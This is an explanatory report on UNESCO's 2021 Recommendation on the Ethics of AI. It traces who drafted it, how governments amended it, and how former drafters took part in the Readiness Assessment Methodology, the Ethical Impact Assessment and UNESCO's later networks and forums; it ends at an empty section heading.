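# What the drafters of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI did after its adoption

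## What was the drafting group, and what replaced it once the Recommendation was adopted?

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a non-binding international instrument that the Member States of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. The Ad Hoc Expert Group (AHEG), 24 independent experts appointed by UNESCO's Director-General in March 2020, wrote the first draft and finished it that September. Governments then commented on the text and negotiated it before adopting it. By December 2021, UNESCO had begun to assemble a different body, the High-Level Expert Group on the Implementation of the Recommendation (the implementation group), to help design the tools for carrying it out. At least one of the drafters, and very probably two, sat on both groups.

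### What a UNESCO Recommendation is

The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) provides for three organs. The General Conference, in which every Member State has one vote, sets policy and meets in ordinary session every two years. An Executive Board of 58 states prepares the Conference's agenda and oversees the programme between sessions. The Director-General heads the Secretariat, which is the permanent staff.

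Under Article IV, the General Conference can adopt a convention by a two-thirds majority or a recommendation by a simple majority. In either case, each Member State must submit the text to its competent authorities within a year of the session's close, and states later report to the Conference on what they have done. The duty is limited, since a government that submits the text and reports but changes nothing breaches no treaty. States do have a political and moral obligation to implement such texts, according to *UNESCO instruments*, the Right to Education Initiative's guide to UNESCO's standards on education.

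UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says that Member States are to apply it "on a voluntary basis". UNESCO's Constitution also bars the organisation from intervening in matters that are essentially domestic. UNESCO therefore puts the Recommendation into practice only with governments that want its help.

The drafting grew out of a study by COMEST, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology. *COMEST* (Sydnes, 2021) describes the commission as an advisory body with 18 appointed members from different professions and parts of the world, and 10 ex-officio members from international scientific organisations. UNESCO decided to create it in 1997, and Sorbonne University's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni appointed to UNESCO's World Commission* (2020) gives 1998 as the year it began. The commission usually produces reports, and earlier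 ones covered nanotechnology, water, energy and the precautionary principle.

In 2019 COMEST produced a preliminary study on the ethics of AI. According to UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, the study found that no global instrument covered all the fields that guide the development and use of AI. That November, the General Conference asked the Director-General to prepare one, in the form of a recommendation, for its next session in 2021. UNESCO's staff gave the drafters a working document, *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics*, as a starting point. It included a chapter on COMEST's work as the "technical basis" of the General Conference's decision. The adopted Recommendation also cites the study, in its paragraph on education, science, culture and communication.

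### The 24 experts

Audrey Azoulay, then Director-General, chose the 24 members from all of UNESCO's regions, aiming for geographical balance. They were to produce a draft that gave due consideration to the environment and the needs of the global south. They were appointed for 24 months, according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*, which would have taken them to about March 2022. The draft was due much sooner, by September 2020 according to the University of Pretoria's *UP Philosophy professor joins prestigious UNESCO ethics commission*, and the group met that deadline.

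The members elected a bureau of six online, with Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, as chair. The rapporteur was Sang Wook Yi (이상욱). His later policy brief for the Korean National Commission for UNESCO, *유네스코 「인공지능 윤리 권고」 이행을 위한 한국의 ‘준비도 평가’* (이, 2024), lists him as a professor of philosophy at Hanyang University. The four vice-chairs were Constanza Gomez Mont, Irena Nesterova, Golestan (Sally) Radwan and Peter-Paul Verbeek.

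Two of the six served on COMEST at some point. Ruttkamp-Bloem's term ran from 2020 to 2023, according to *Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem* (2020), a short biography from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Verbeek was appointed earlier, under Azoulay's predecessor Irina Bokova, according to the University of Twente's *Peter-Paul Verbeek in UNESCO Commission on Ethics*. But COMEST is a standing commission, separate from the temporary drafting group, so a later COMEST post does not show that the AHEG was still working.

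The pandemic kept the whole process online. The experts spent six weeks, from late March to early May 2020, in working groups under six coordinators, and produced a first version in May. For five days in April, more than 40 observers from Member States and intergovernmental organisations attended the discussions and sent in written comments, so governments were involved well before the text formally became theirs. UNESCO and its partners held a public consultation on the first version from late June to early August. The AHEG then met from 31 August to 4 September to revise it, with more than 100 observers attending, including delegates from 43 Member States.

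Public sources confirm 12 of the 24 names. UNESCO's own account of the bureau and the coordinators supplies nine. The other three come from separate notices:

- Edson Prestes, of the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil, appears in the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Member in the News*, which mistakes the planned instrument for an international law.
- Amandeep Singh Gill then directed a Geneva-based project on digital health and AI, according to India Education Diary's *Amandeep Singh Gill appointed on UNESCO Panel focusing on Ethics*.
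- Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a computer scientist at King Saud University and a member of Saudi Arabia's Shura Council, has the AHEG in her official biography in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*.

| Member | Part in the AHEG | Source for the membership |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem | Chair; working-group coordinator | UNESCO |
| Sang Wook Yi | Rapporteur | UNESCO |
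| Constanza Gomez Mont | Vice-chair | UNESCO |
| Irena Nesterova | Vice-chair | UNESCO |
| Golestan (Sally) Radwan | Vice-chair; working-group coordinator | UNESCO |
| Peter-Paul Verbeek | Vice-chair; working-group coordinator | UNESCO |
| Robert Kroplewski | Working-group coordinator | UNESCO |
| Julie Owono | Working-group coordinator | UNESCO |
| Yi Zeng | Working-group coordinator | UNESCO |
| Amandeep Singh Gill | Member | India Education Diary |
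| Edson Prestes | Member | IEEE Robotics and Automation Society |
| Latifa Al-Abdulkarim | Member | United Nations |

These sources do not name the other 12 members, so a person missing from the table may still have been a drafter.

The experts were "independent" in that they did not sit as delegates of their countries, but some had close ties to governments. Yi Zeng's own page, BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, lists him as a member since 2019 of an AI governance committee of China's Ministry of Science and Technology, and as a consultation expert since 2020 for China's National Commission for UNESCO.

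### From the experts' draft to the states' text

The AHEG's final product, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), is dated 7 September 2020. UNESCO sent it to Member States that month and asked for written comments by the end of the year. The fullest account of what happened next is UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). Forty-eight Member States and two observers replied with specific changes to the text, and the Secretariat spent January and February 2021 working their comments in. The revised draft went out in March for a special committee of technical and legal experts, as UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021) records. These were new experts, designated by the Member States.

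The committee met online from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June 2021, with around 300 participants from 102 Member States and a number of observers. The April session covered only a small part of the text. To catch up, delegates held informal consultations in June for more than 40 hours over 12 days, and went through over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. Only the formal plenary could make decisions, and some states used it to reopen points that the consultations had settled.

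The AHEG had no part in those decisions. The committee elected its own bureau, with a chair from Kuwait, a rapporteur from Namibia and vice-chairs from Spain, Slovenia, Mexico and Bangladesh, none of them from the AHEG's bureau. UNESCO's report of the meeting records only one intervention by a drafter. Some delegations feared that a preamble paragraph on law and ethics could suggest that human rights law was no longer fit for purpose and that ethics should replace it. The chair of the AHEG explained the intention behind the paragraph and assured them that nobody meant to replace law. The states still insisted on a clear hierarchy, with human rights law as the most important source, and settled on softer wording about the guidance ethical values can offer.

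Another drafter, Zeng, "also contribute[d] to the intergovernmental consultation process as a representative of China", according to *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics*, a page from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs. If that is right, Zeng's influence at this stage formally came from representing a government, not from membership of the AHEG. Other members may have joined national delegations too, but the rapporteur's report names countries and rarely individuals.

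The states used their power to change the text. They stopped calling access to information a right, though privacy remained one. They moved three preamble paragraphs listing earlier documents, including some on which the experts had based their work, to an annex of the meeting's report. Russia proposed the phrase "on a voluntary basis", which several delegations accepted although they thought it redundant. The states kept a provision against giving AI systems legal personality, although Japan wanted to leave that discussion open. They also kept a paragraph rooted in Ubuntu, the African philosophy that a person is a person through other people, after the United Kingdom asked where the paragraph came from. The committee approved some paragraphs "as original", meaning as they stood in the draft of March 2021. The Secretariat had already revised the experts' text by then, so this alone does not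 show that the wording was the experts' own.

The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021, according to the adopted text. UNESCO's web page gives 24 November, the last day of the session.

The final chapters of the Recommendation leave the follow-up to Member States and to UNESCO, including COMEST and two bioethics committees that it names, and give the AHEG no further task. UNESCO does not seem to have announced a formal end to the group, and members' biographies disagree about its status. The World Economic Forum's *Edson Prestes e Silva Júnior* lists Prestes as a "Former Member", while Zeng's page gives the membership as "2020-", with no end year, though that entry may be out of date. Most likely, the AHEG's work ended once governments had its draft, and the appointments lapsed in early 2022 if the reported 24 months are correct.

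### The implementation group

The Recommendation called for UNESCO to develop a set of methods, including one questionnaire for judging how ready a country is to carry out the Recommendation and another for judging the ethical effects of a particular AI system. The implementation group existed to help with this. An undated UNESCO flyer, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the group's purpose as "to assist in developing innovative tools and methodologies" and describes it as one of several new initiatives, alongside a global forum and a network of experts for governments to call on. The group is easy to confuse with the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, an older, unrelated body that is also abbreviated HLEG.

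The economist Dietmar Harhoff had been a member of the new group since December 2021, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Bucharest Conference on “Building a Global Ethical Framework for AI* (2022). So the group was taking shape within weeks of the adoption, before the AHEG's reported term had run out. Zeng's page gives 2022 as the starting year, perhaps because members joined at different times.

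Zeng is the clearest case of someone who sat on both groups, since the same page has a separate entry for each. The evidence for Ruttkamp-Bloem is good but less clear. The World Science Forum's *Professor Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem*, a biography from 2022, describes her as the former chair of the drafting group and a current member of "the AHEG working on implementing the Recommendation". No AHEG had that job, so the phrase almost certainly refers to the implementation group by the older, more familiar name.

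Harhoff, by contrast, is not among the known drafters, and the institute's account of the UNESCO role mentions only the implementation group. UNESCO seems to have recruited at least some new people for that group, which would make sense, as designing an assessment method takes somewhat different skills from drafting a statement of principles. It is unclear how many were new, because there appears to be no public list of the group's members and no source shows whether the ten other drafters in the table joined it.

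## What part did former members have in UNESCO's two assessment tools?

Former members wrote both tools into the Recommendation, but the Secretariat designed them. The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is the questionnaire for countries, and the Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) is the one for individual AI systems. The AHEG added both to its draft in the late summer of 2020, but some of what it had proposed was cut before governments adopted the text. The Secretariat then took advice from the implementation group, which included Yi Zeng and very probably Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem. It is hard to tell how much either of them contributed.

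### How the tools got into the Recommendation

UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), the first draft the AHEG produced, was finished in May and contained neither tool. It left assessment to governments. Member States were to introduce impact assessments of AI systems, and public authorities were to examine the systems they already used or planned to use. The draft included some ideas for monitoring, such as an observatory and a "compliance meter" with which developers could measure their own adherence. But it didn't give UNESCO the job of developing an assessment method, and it didn't cover how ready a country was.

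Both tools are in the AHEG's final draft of September 2020. Paragraph 49 commits UNESCO to developing a readiness assessment and to helping states develop a "globally accepted methodology" for ethical impact assessment. The experts also moved impact assessment from a paragraph near the end of the policy chapter to the front, making it the first policy area. UNESCO then sent this draft to governments for written comments, so the tools were in the text before the states began to negotiate it.

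The idea may still have come from governments. Yi, the AHEG's rapporteur, traces the RAM to questions that Member States raised while UNESCO was collecting views on the draft. Many states agreed with the principles and with the need for concrete policies, but said they lacked the administrative capacity or the money. Some could not tell how to turn the principles into policies that suited their institutions. Yi does not say when states raised these questions, but the RAM was in the draft by early September, so at least some governments had probably done so during that summer's consultations, which produced more than 50,000 comments according to UNESCO. The Secretariat's ethics staff, who supported the AHEG throughout, may also have contributed to the idea. Most likely, states described a problem and the drafters, perhaps with help from staff, proposed the tool as an answer.

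The text then changed again before delegates approved it on 25 June 2021, the date on UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The main differences that bear on the tools are these:

| Provision | AHEG draft, May 2020 | AHEG draft, September 2020 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness assessment | None | UNESCO to develop a method for Member States | The same, for "interested" Member States |
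| Ethical impact assessment | Governments to introduce their own assessments | UNESCO to help develop a "globally accepted" method | UNESCO to help develop a "UNESCO" method, for interested states |
| Comparison of countries | No index | UNESCO could publish a "comparative index" of AI ethics policies | No index |
| UNESCO training materials on the EIA | None | None | UNESCO could supply them for officials and others |
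| Testing before release | No specific provision | No specific provision | Developers and others to test systems that pose risks to human rights before putting them on the market |

The word "interested" makes the tools voluntary, like the Recommendation as a whole. Calling the method "UNESCO" rather than "globally accepted" is also a smaller claim, because it leaves other organisations and governments free to prefer their own. Dropping the index probably affected the RAM's design most, as UNESCO later promised not to use the RAM to rank countries. But some changes strengthened the text, such as the new provision on testing. It is unclear whether staff or delegates proposed each change.

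### How the Secretariat and the experts made the RAM

The outline of the RAM goes back to a single sentence by the drafters. Paragraph 49 lists nine respects in which countries may be more or less ready: scientific, technological, economic, educational, legal, regulatory, infrastructural, societal and cultural. The list is identical in the draft of September 2020 and in the adopted text. The RAM's five dimensions are the same nine words, mostly in pairs:

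- legal and regulatory
- social and cultural
- scientific and educational
- economic
- technological and infrastructural

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) briefly describes how the Secretariat filled in this outline. Staff first did desk research to break the dimensions down into indicators that a country could measure or describe. They then wrote a "zero draft", a preliminary text for others to criticise. The implementation group, which had more than 20 experts, split into five subgroups that each discussed one dimension in detail, and the Secretariat refined the draft after hearing from them. UNESCO was still assembling the group in December 2021 and launched both tools in Prague on 13 December 2022, so the work took about a year.

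The experts in the implementation group had a smaller role than the AHEG, because they commented on a draft by staff instead of writing their own. Their comments may still have changed the questionnaire a good deal, but only a comparison with the zero draft would show how much.

### From questions to a country report

An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment in each country. A national team supports the work, with members from UNESCO's staff, the country's National Commission for UNESCO, the government, universities, civil society and business. UNESCO adapts the procedure to the country and the budget.

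The questionnaire opens with five general questions, such as which ministries are responsible for AI and whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service. The rest are statistical and descriptive questions under the five dimensions. The assessors can take many of the statistics, such as a country's score on a cybersecurity index or the gap between men's and women's internet use, from public datasets. If a dataset leaves the country out, they may use local figures.

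The descriptive questions usually start with whether a law or policy exists and go on to its quality. A country with a national AI strategy, for example, answers ten further questions, including whether the strategy has a budget and a lead body, whether it refers to human rights, and whether anyone has evaluated its results. Other parts of the RAM cover subjects that AI policy often neglects, including the land and water that AI uses and whether enough online content exists to train AI systems in a country's indigenous languages. The economic part is much more general. It covers labour markets, investment and output because, Yi explains, ethical institutions need public money.

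The assessors need not answer every question, but they should cover every category. They can also add details beyond the questions, and UNESCO particularly wants them to explain what stands in the way of better policy, whether a lack of resources or capacity, or politics. The result is a country report on each dimension and a roadmap of changes to institutions, laws and skills. UNESCO uses the findings to decide what help to offer and shares them on its online observatory.

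UNESCO says the aim is not to rank countries, though it allows comparisons on particular topics so that countries can learn from each other. But many of the statistics are scores from other organisations' indexes, so they still introduce rankings in practice.

### The Dutch assessment

The Netherlands is a useful example because there is an outside check on one of the main findings. The assessors came from TNO Vector, part of the Dutch research organisation TNO, and worked for the ministries of education and the interior. They collected and analysed data on about a hundred indicators and drew on earlier research by TNO and others, according to TNO Vector's *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI* (2025). In 2024 they held two workshops with experts from UNESCO, three ministries, four universities, an employers' federation, an AI industry coalition and a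 legal non-profit organisation. The recommendations came partly from these workshops.

Several findings correspond to questions in the RAM. On regulation, the assessors found that the government closely follows the European Union's AI rules and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. On public services, the country scores above average in the United Nations' e-government indexes, two of which are RAM indicators. On transparency, the assessors pointed to the central algorithm register, a public list of algorithms that government bodies use, and concluded that it strengthens public trust. They did not conclude that the country was ready, and their recommendations stress that AI governance needs continuous attention.

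The register looks weaker in an October 2024 report by the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examined 70 government organisations. The organisations said they were using, or had used, 433 AI systems, and only 5% of these, around 22, were in the register, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024). The figure exaggerates the gap somewhat, as 167 of the systems were still experimental and not all systems have to be registered. Even so, a register can exist, and count in a country's favour, while most of the systems in use are missing from it. The RAM includes follow-up questions on whether anyone has evaluated a policy, but an assessment that relies on existing documents is limited by the quality of the evaluations it finds.

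The assessors' independence was also limited, closer to a consultant's than an auditor's. Ministries of the government under assessment commissioned the work, and TNO Vector described its independent position as one it usually takes when working with the Dutch government. One of its researchers also named TNO's own projects, including a Dutch language model, as ways to take the recommendations further. None of this makes the findings wrong.

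There is no sign that a former member took part in this work. TNO Vector names the organisations at the workshops but not the people, so Peter-Paul Verbeek, the AHEG's Dutch vice-chair, may have been involved.

### How the EIA works

The EIA is closer to the Recommendation's ethical content, because it applies the principles directly to a system. Yi describes it as the micro-level tool and the RAM as the macro-level one, and considers it the more obviously relevant of the two to carrying out the Recommendation. It begins with four chapters of scoping questions:

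1. the purpose of the assessment
2. proportionality and the avoidance of harm
3. the roles and responsibilities of the people involved in the project
4. the part that outside groups should have in governing it

Seven more chapters cover safety and security; fairness, non-discrimination and diversity; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight; transparency and accountability; and public awareness and literacy.

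Suppose a city wants an AI system to select benefit claims for fraud checks. The scoping questions would probably cover whether the city needs AI for this, what harm a mistaken flag could do and who is responsible for the system. Under fairness, the assessors would ask whether the system flags some groups more often than others, and under human oversight, whether an official makes the final decision.

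The structure of these chapters came from the AHEG, whoever wrote the individual questions. The AHEG's draft of May 2020 had 12 principles in two groups. The experts reorganised them into ten that summer, and the adopted text keeps those ten in the same order, with small changes of wording. The EIA covers all ten. It moves proportionality and the involvement of different groups into the scoping questions, merges transparency with accountability, and gives the other six a chapter each.

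A government or company can use the EIA before or after it releases a system. Yi thinks the design stage is ideal, since the developers can still change the system in response. A later assessment can consider harm that has already happened and help put it right. Timing matters particularly for generative AI. Yi notes that UNESCO, on its web page about the EIA, criticises companies for releasing such systems to the public as a kind of experiment, without a proper review.

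UNESCO's account of the zero draft and the five subgroups is about the RAM. The EIA may have been developed in a similar way, because the implementation group was set up to help with both tools.

### What individual members contributed

The most direct statement about a former member concerns Ruttkamp-Bloem, who "contributed significantly to developing its implementation tools", according to her United Nations biography. This is plausible, since she was probably in the implementation group. But organisations often write such biographies from material the person supplies, and this one does not mention which tool or dimension she worked on, or what changed as a result.

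Zeng's entry on the same page mentions his membership of the AHEG but not the tools, and Latifa Al-Abdulkarim's mentions only the Recommendation. The RAM credits the Secretariat and the group with its design but doesn't name any of the experts, so it doesn't show whether either of them took part.

Other people on the implementation group had no known part in the drafting. One was Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, whose United Nations biography lists the group among her posts. If Zeng and Ruttkamp-Bloem were the only former members, they made up less than a tenth of it. Former members therefore appear to have been a minority among the advisers to a project that staff ran. They may still have had more influence than their numbers suggest, especially since one of them had chaired the group that wrote the principles.

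Yi appears to have written about the tools as an informed outsider. In his August 2024 brief, he relies on UNESCO's website for the make-up of the national teams and the number of participating countries, and he doesn't mention any role in designing either tool. He contributed by assessing whether the tools were useful to his own country.

### Which countries have used the RAM

Yi counted four countries that had finished the RAM: Brazil, Chile, Morocco and Senegal. Another 51 were still working on it: 18 in Africa, 12 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 10 in Asia and the Pacific, 8 in Europe and North America, and 3 in the Arab region. He considered none of these countries a leader in AI, and only the Netherlands technologically advanced. The United States, China, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, Singapore and Korea had not taken part.

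Yi expected most of them to go on doing so. Countries like these already have their own AI strategies and institutions, so they may see the RAM as unnecessary. He added that they may also find it a nuisance, because its conclusions could contradict what the government is already doing. Korea was about to set up a national AI committee and had announced that it wanted to be one of the top three countries in AI. Yi saw no pressing reason for Korea to take the assessment at that stage, but he thought it could use the RAM and a similar World Bank tool to look for gaps in its policies.

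By Yi's account, the RAM began with governments that wanted to act on the Recommendation but lacked the means, so it should attract countries with fewer resources. He also points out that many of these countries see AI as a chance to catch up quickly with richer ones, which gives them a practical reason to take part. The absence of the leading powers still limits what the RAM can achieve. It can help a government regulate and buy AI systems, but it has little influence over the countries where companies develop the most capable ones.

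By May 2025 more than 60 countries were preparing reports, according to TNO Vector, and the Netherlands had become the first in Europe to complete one. UNDP, the UN's development agency, posted its *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* in November 2025. These figures do not show how many governments changed a law or a budget because of a report.

The Korea Information Society Development Institute, a government research institute, used UNESCO's EIA as a reference for its own ethical impact assessment, publishing a draft in November 2023 and a final version in 2024. The institute built the assessment on ethical standards that Korea had been developing since 2020 and designed it for types of AI products and services. Yi regards this as a leading example of how Korea is carrying out the Recommendation. He also wanted the AI law that the National Assembly was then preparing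 to include elements of UNESCO's EIA. He advised the government to avoid giving scores in the assessments and to help companies see what they lack and how to fix it.

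## Did former members advise governments and take part in UNESCO's forums?

Some did, but there are few documented cases. Constanza Gomez Mont, one of the AHEG's vice-chairs, has the clearest role in UNESCO's own programmes. She helps lead a network of civil society organisations and universities. In their own countries, Sang Wook Yi wrote policy advice for Korea's National Commission for UNESCO, and Latifa Al-Abdulkarim's official biography describes her as an adviser to the Saudi government. It is unclear whether any former member has worked through AI Ethics Experts Without Borders (AIEB), the network UNESCO set up to advise governments.

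### How AIEB works

AIEB is a pool of experts who help governments carry out the Recommendation when asked. UNESCO launched it at the Global Forum in February 2024, according to *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024), a catalogue of projects published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Its members can be independent consultants, academics, civil servants or company employees. They need experience designing or carrying out policies on the ethical governance of AI.

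A UNESCO brochure (2023) gave an email address for anyone who wanted to take part, but volunteering is not enough to get in. The University of Ottawa announced that Thomas Hervé Mboa Nkoudou, an assistant professor of communication there, had "been selected to join". Mboa Nkoudou studies AI and development from a decolonial perspective and is not among the known drafters. The university does not say who selected him or on what criteria.

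UNESCO's brochure describes the experts as available "on needs basis" but doesn't explain how a government applies. Requests probably go through the Secretariat's AI ethics staff, whose address ITU lists as the network's contact. A RAM report would be a natural starting point.

The experts advise on policy and legislation, help countries use the RAM and the EIA, and train officials, regulators, civil society groups and companies. They also contribute to UNESCO's publications on putting the Recommendation into practice. For example, if a RAM report found that a country had no rules for buying AI systems, an expert might help a ministry draft them and then train the officials who would apply them.

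Much of the money comes from the European Union. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, EU Partner to Expedite Ethical Rule Implementation on Artificial Intelligence* reports that UNESCO and the European Commission agreed on a budget of €4 million to help poorer countries develop their own laws and strategies. Digital Watch's *UNESCO and EU are partnering to accelerate the implementation of Recommendations* attributes the whole sum to the Commission. The €4 million also had to pay for the Global Forum and a toolkit on AI for people who work in the courts, so AIEB received only part of it. Neither account shows how the money was divided or whether the experts are paid.

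By September 2026 the network had experts from more than 50 countries, according to the University of Ottawa. The figure reflects how widely UNESCO has recruited, but not how many experts there are or how many governments have used them. Joining only makes an expert available. A government still has to ask for help, and UNESCO has to find the right person.

Neither ITU nor the University of Ottawa lists the members of the AIEB network or describes an assignment by a former member of the drafting group. Several former members would easily qualify, including Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem and Yi Zeng, who are academics with years of experience in AI policy. ITU names the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng is a professor, among AIEB's academic partners, but the Academy is so large that this is very weak evidence that Zeng belongs to the network.

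### The four Global Forums

UNESCO designed the Global Forum as a yearly meeting where governments could learn from each other and hear about new research, but the forums have taken place 14 to 16 months apart.

| Forum | Date | What UNESCO launched there |
|---|---|---|
| Prague, Czech Republic | December 2022 | The RAM and the EIA |
| Slovenia | February 2024 | AIEB |
| Bangkok, Thailand | June 2025 | A network of civil society organisations and universities |
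| Riyadh, Saudi Arabia | September 2026 | No launch in the news reports |

The European Union has helped to pay for the forums since 2024, according to DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first forum took place in Prague during the Czech Republic's presidency of the Council of the European Union. There is no firm evidence of what any former member said there or in Slovenia. Zeng and Ruttkamp-Bloem would have been obvious speakers in Prague, because UNESCO was presenting tools on which the implementation group had advised, but it is only a guess that they spoke.

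The Bangkok forum, held from 24 to 27 June 2025, is better documented. More than 1,000 people attended, according to Globethics (2025), an organisation that works on ethics in higher education. On 26 June UNESCO launched the Global CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics and Policy ("CSO" stands for civil society organisation), whose members are organisations that want more influence over how governments and international bodies regulate AI. The network is separate from AIEB, which consists of individuals who advise governments.

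Gomez Mont is one of 12 members of the Coordination Group that leads this network, according to Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins UNESCO’s Global CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics*. She is the founder and president of C Minds, an organisation in Mexico that works on technology, society and the environment in Latin America. The other 11 come from organisations such as IT for Change in India, Derechos Digitales in Chile and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and none is a known drafter of the Recommendation. Achim Rosemann of UNESCO's AI ethics unit coordinates the network, and the unit told Media Rights Agenda by email in July 2025 that it could join, so the Secretariat kept much of the day-to-day control.

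Gomez Mont's seat is a continuing responsibility, so it matters more than an appearance on a panel. The network's members decide its objectives and scope together, which gives the Coordination Group some room to shape them. At the launch, Fadi Daou of Globethics argued that AI is not neutral and that civil society needs the means to influence policy. Daou cited early results from a Globethics survey, in which organisations lacked technical expertise, money, and knowledge of how to take part. Globethics does not mention Gomez Mont in its account of the session, so it is unclear whether she spoke. It is also unclear what she has done in the group since.

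None of the named organisers of the Bangkok forum was a former member. Theodore Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University in Spain, sat on the programme committee, chaired the research workshop and moderated a panel on AI in science, according to the university's *Theodore Lechterman leads discussion on AI in Scientific Research*. IRCAI's *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum on the Ethics* (2026) records that the workshop's 36 abstracts came from a global call for papers by UNESCO and IRCAI, a research centre on AI in Slovenia. The call was open, so it gave former members no special advantage.

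Regulators met separately on 24 June, when Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority attended a closed session on the new Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities, the authority reports (CNPD, 2025). The session covered how the network would work and its members' first priorities. These matters concern the bodies that enforce AI rules, and the drafters had no obvious part in them.

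The fourth forum opened in Riyadh on 15 September 2026, alongside a large Saudi summit on AI. Its theme was better global cooperation on the ethical governance of AI. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reports that UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, warned that governance was struggling to keep up with the technology. Regnér wanted all countries to have a fair part in governing AI and said the forum would look at how to put ethical principles into practice. The head of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi, argued for shared principles that each country adapts to its own priorities and culture.

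Xinhua quoted only two speakers, neither of whom was a drafter, but the organisers expected more than 100, according to the agency's report in Chinese. The timetable on the registration site, the United Nations' *4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists the hours of an afternoon session but no speakers. Former members may well have been on the programme, particularly Al-Abdulkarim, a Saudi AI expert.

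### Women4Ethical AI

UNESCO launched Women4Ethical AI in April 2023 to help governments and companies give women an equal part in designing and using AI. UNESCO said at the time that women made up only 12% of AI researchers worldwide and 20% of technical staff in machine learning companies. The Recommendation's policy area on gender calls for dedicated funding for measures that support women and girls, and UNESCO created the platform to speed up work in this area.

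The platform began with 17 experts from universities, civil society, companies and regulators, according to AIwire's *UNESCO Launches Women4Ethical AI Expert Platform* (2023). They were to share research, contribute to a collection of good practices, promote algorithms and data that do not discriminate, and encourage more women and girls to work in AI. Neither of the co-chairs is a known drafter of the Recommendation: Gabriela Ramos was then in charge of UNESCO's social and human sciences work, and Alessandra Sala was director of AI and data science at the image company Shutterstock.

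Six of the 12 known drafters are women: Ruttkamp-Bloem, Gomez Mont, Al-Abdulkarim, Irena Nesterova, Golestan Radwan and Julie Owono. Any of them could be among the 17, but the launch announcement named only the co-chairs. Joining the platform would be more like joining AIEB than advising a particular government.

### Work in members' own countries

Zeng's research centre was quick to offer its help. In February 2022, about three months after the adoption, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance announced that it was supporting the Recommendation voluntarily through four projects:

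- AI Governance Online, a service with which companies, governments and the public could check their own conduct, with the Recommendation at its core.
- The AI for SDGs Think Tank, a public collection of cases in which AI serves the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.
- The Cultural Interactions Engine, which uses AI to find connections between the cultural sites on UNESCO's World Heritage List.
- The AI Carbon Efficiency Observatory, which draws on published research to judge whether uses of AI are worth their carbon emissions.

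The first project has the closest connection to the Recommendation. The centre had already added the text to Linking AI Principles, a tool for comparing sets of AI principles. The other three fit UNESCO's wider aims, but the centre could have run most of them without the Recommendation. The announcement mainly describes plans, and it is unclear how far the centre got with them or whether any government used the results.

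None of the four projects counts as advising the Chinese government, although the centre also promised to give governments feedback. Zeng's seat on the science ministry's AI governance committee is better evidence that he advised the government, but he held that seat before he joined the AHEG.

Two drafters approached the follow-up differently. The centre described AI Governance Online as a "self-regulation service". In her March 2023 lecture, *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, Ruttkamp-Bloem (2023) set out the drawbacks of leaving AI to self-regulation, including human rights violations, bias, threats to privacy and "ethics blue-washing", in which companies make misleading claims about how ethical they are. She pointed out that groups in the United States and China file and receive most AI patents, and argued that global regulation was still necessary because AI can harm people's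 lives at a deep level. Ramos similarly wrote in UNESCO's brochure that the Recommendation marked the end of the self-regulatory model. The two approaches can coexist, as a company can use a tool like Zeng's to prepare for binding rules, though the tool has much less force if no such rules follow.

Ruttkamp-Bloem gave this lecture at a workshop on machine learning for citizen science, so it was public speaking, not advice to a government. Her World Science Forum biography lists her UNESCO roles, including rapporteur of COMEST, and a place on an ethics roundtable at the African Union's development agency. The roundtable is consultative, but it serves a continental body. None of these entries shows that she advised South Africa's government, though she may have done so.

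The evidence on Gomez Mont in Mexico is similar. C Minds calls itself a "think-and-action-tank", which suggests practical projects as well as research, and it works across Latin America. Her position there and her seat in UNESCO's network make it plausible that she has advised Mexican officials, but neither is evidence of a particular assignment.

Al-Abdulkarim is the most direct example of a government adviser, since the United Nations biography describes her as an AI adviser to the Saudi government. It does not say when or on what she advised, so she may have started before the Recommendation existed. Yi's brief on Korea is a less direct example because he wrote it for a National Commission and not for a ministry. But the brief is dated, advises on the Recommendation itself, and makes specific proposals that the government could accept or reject.

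## Which former members went on to other international bodies, and what did they do there?

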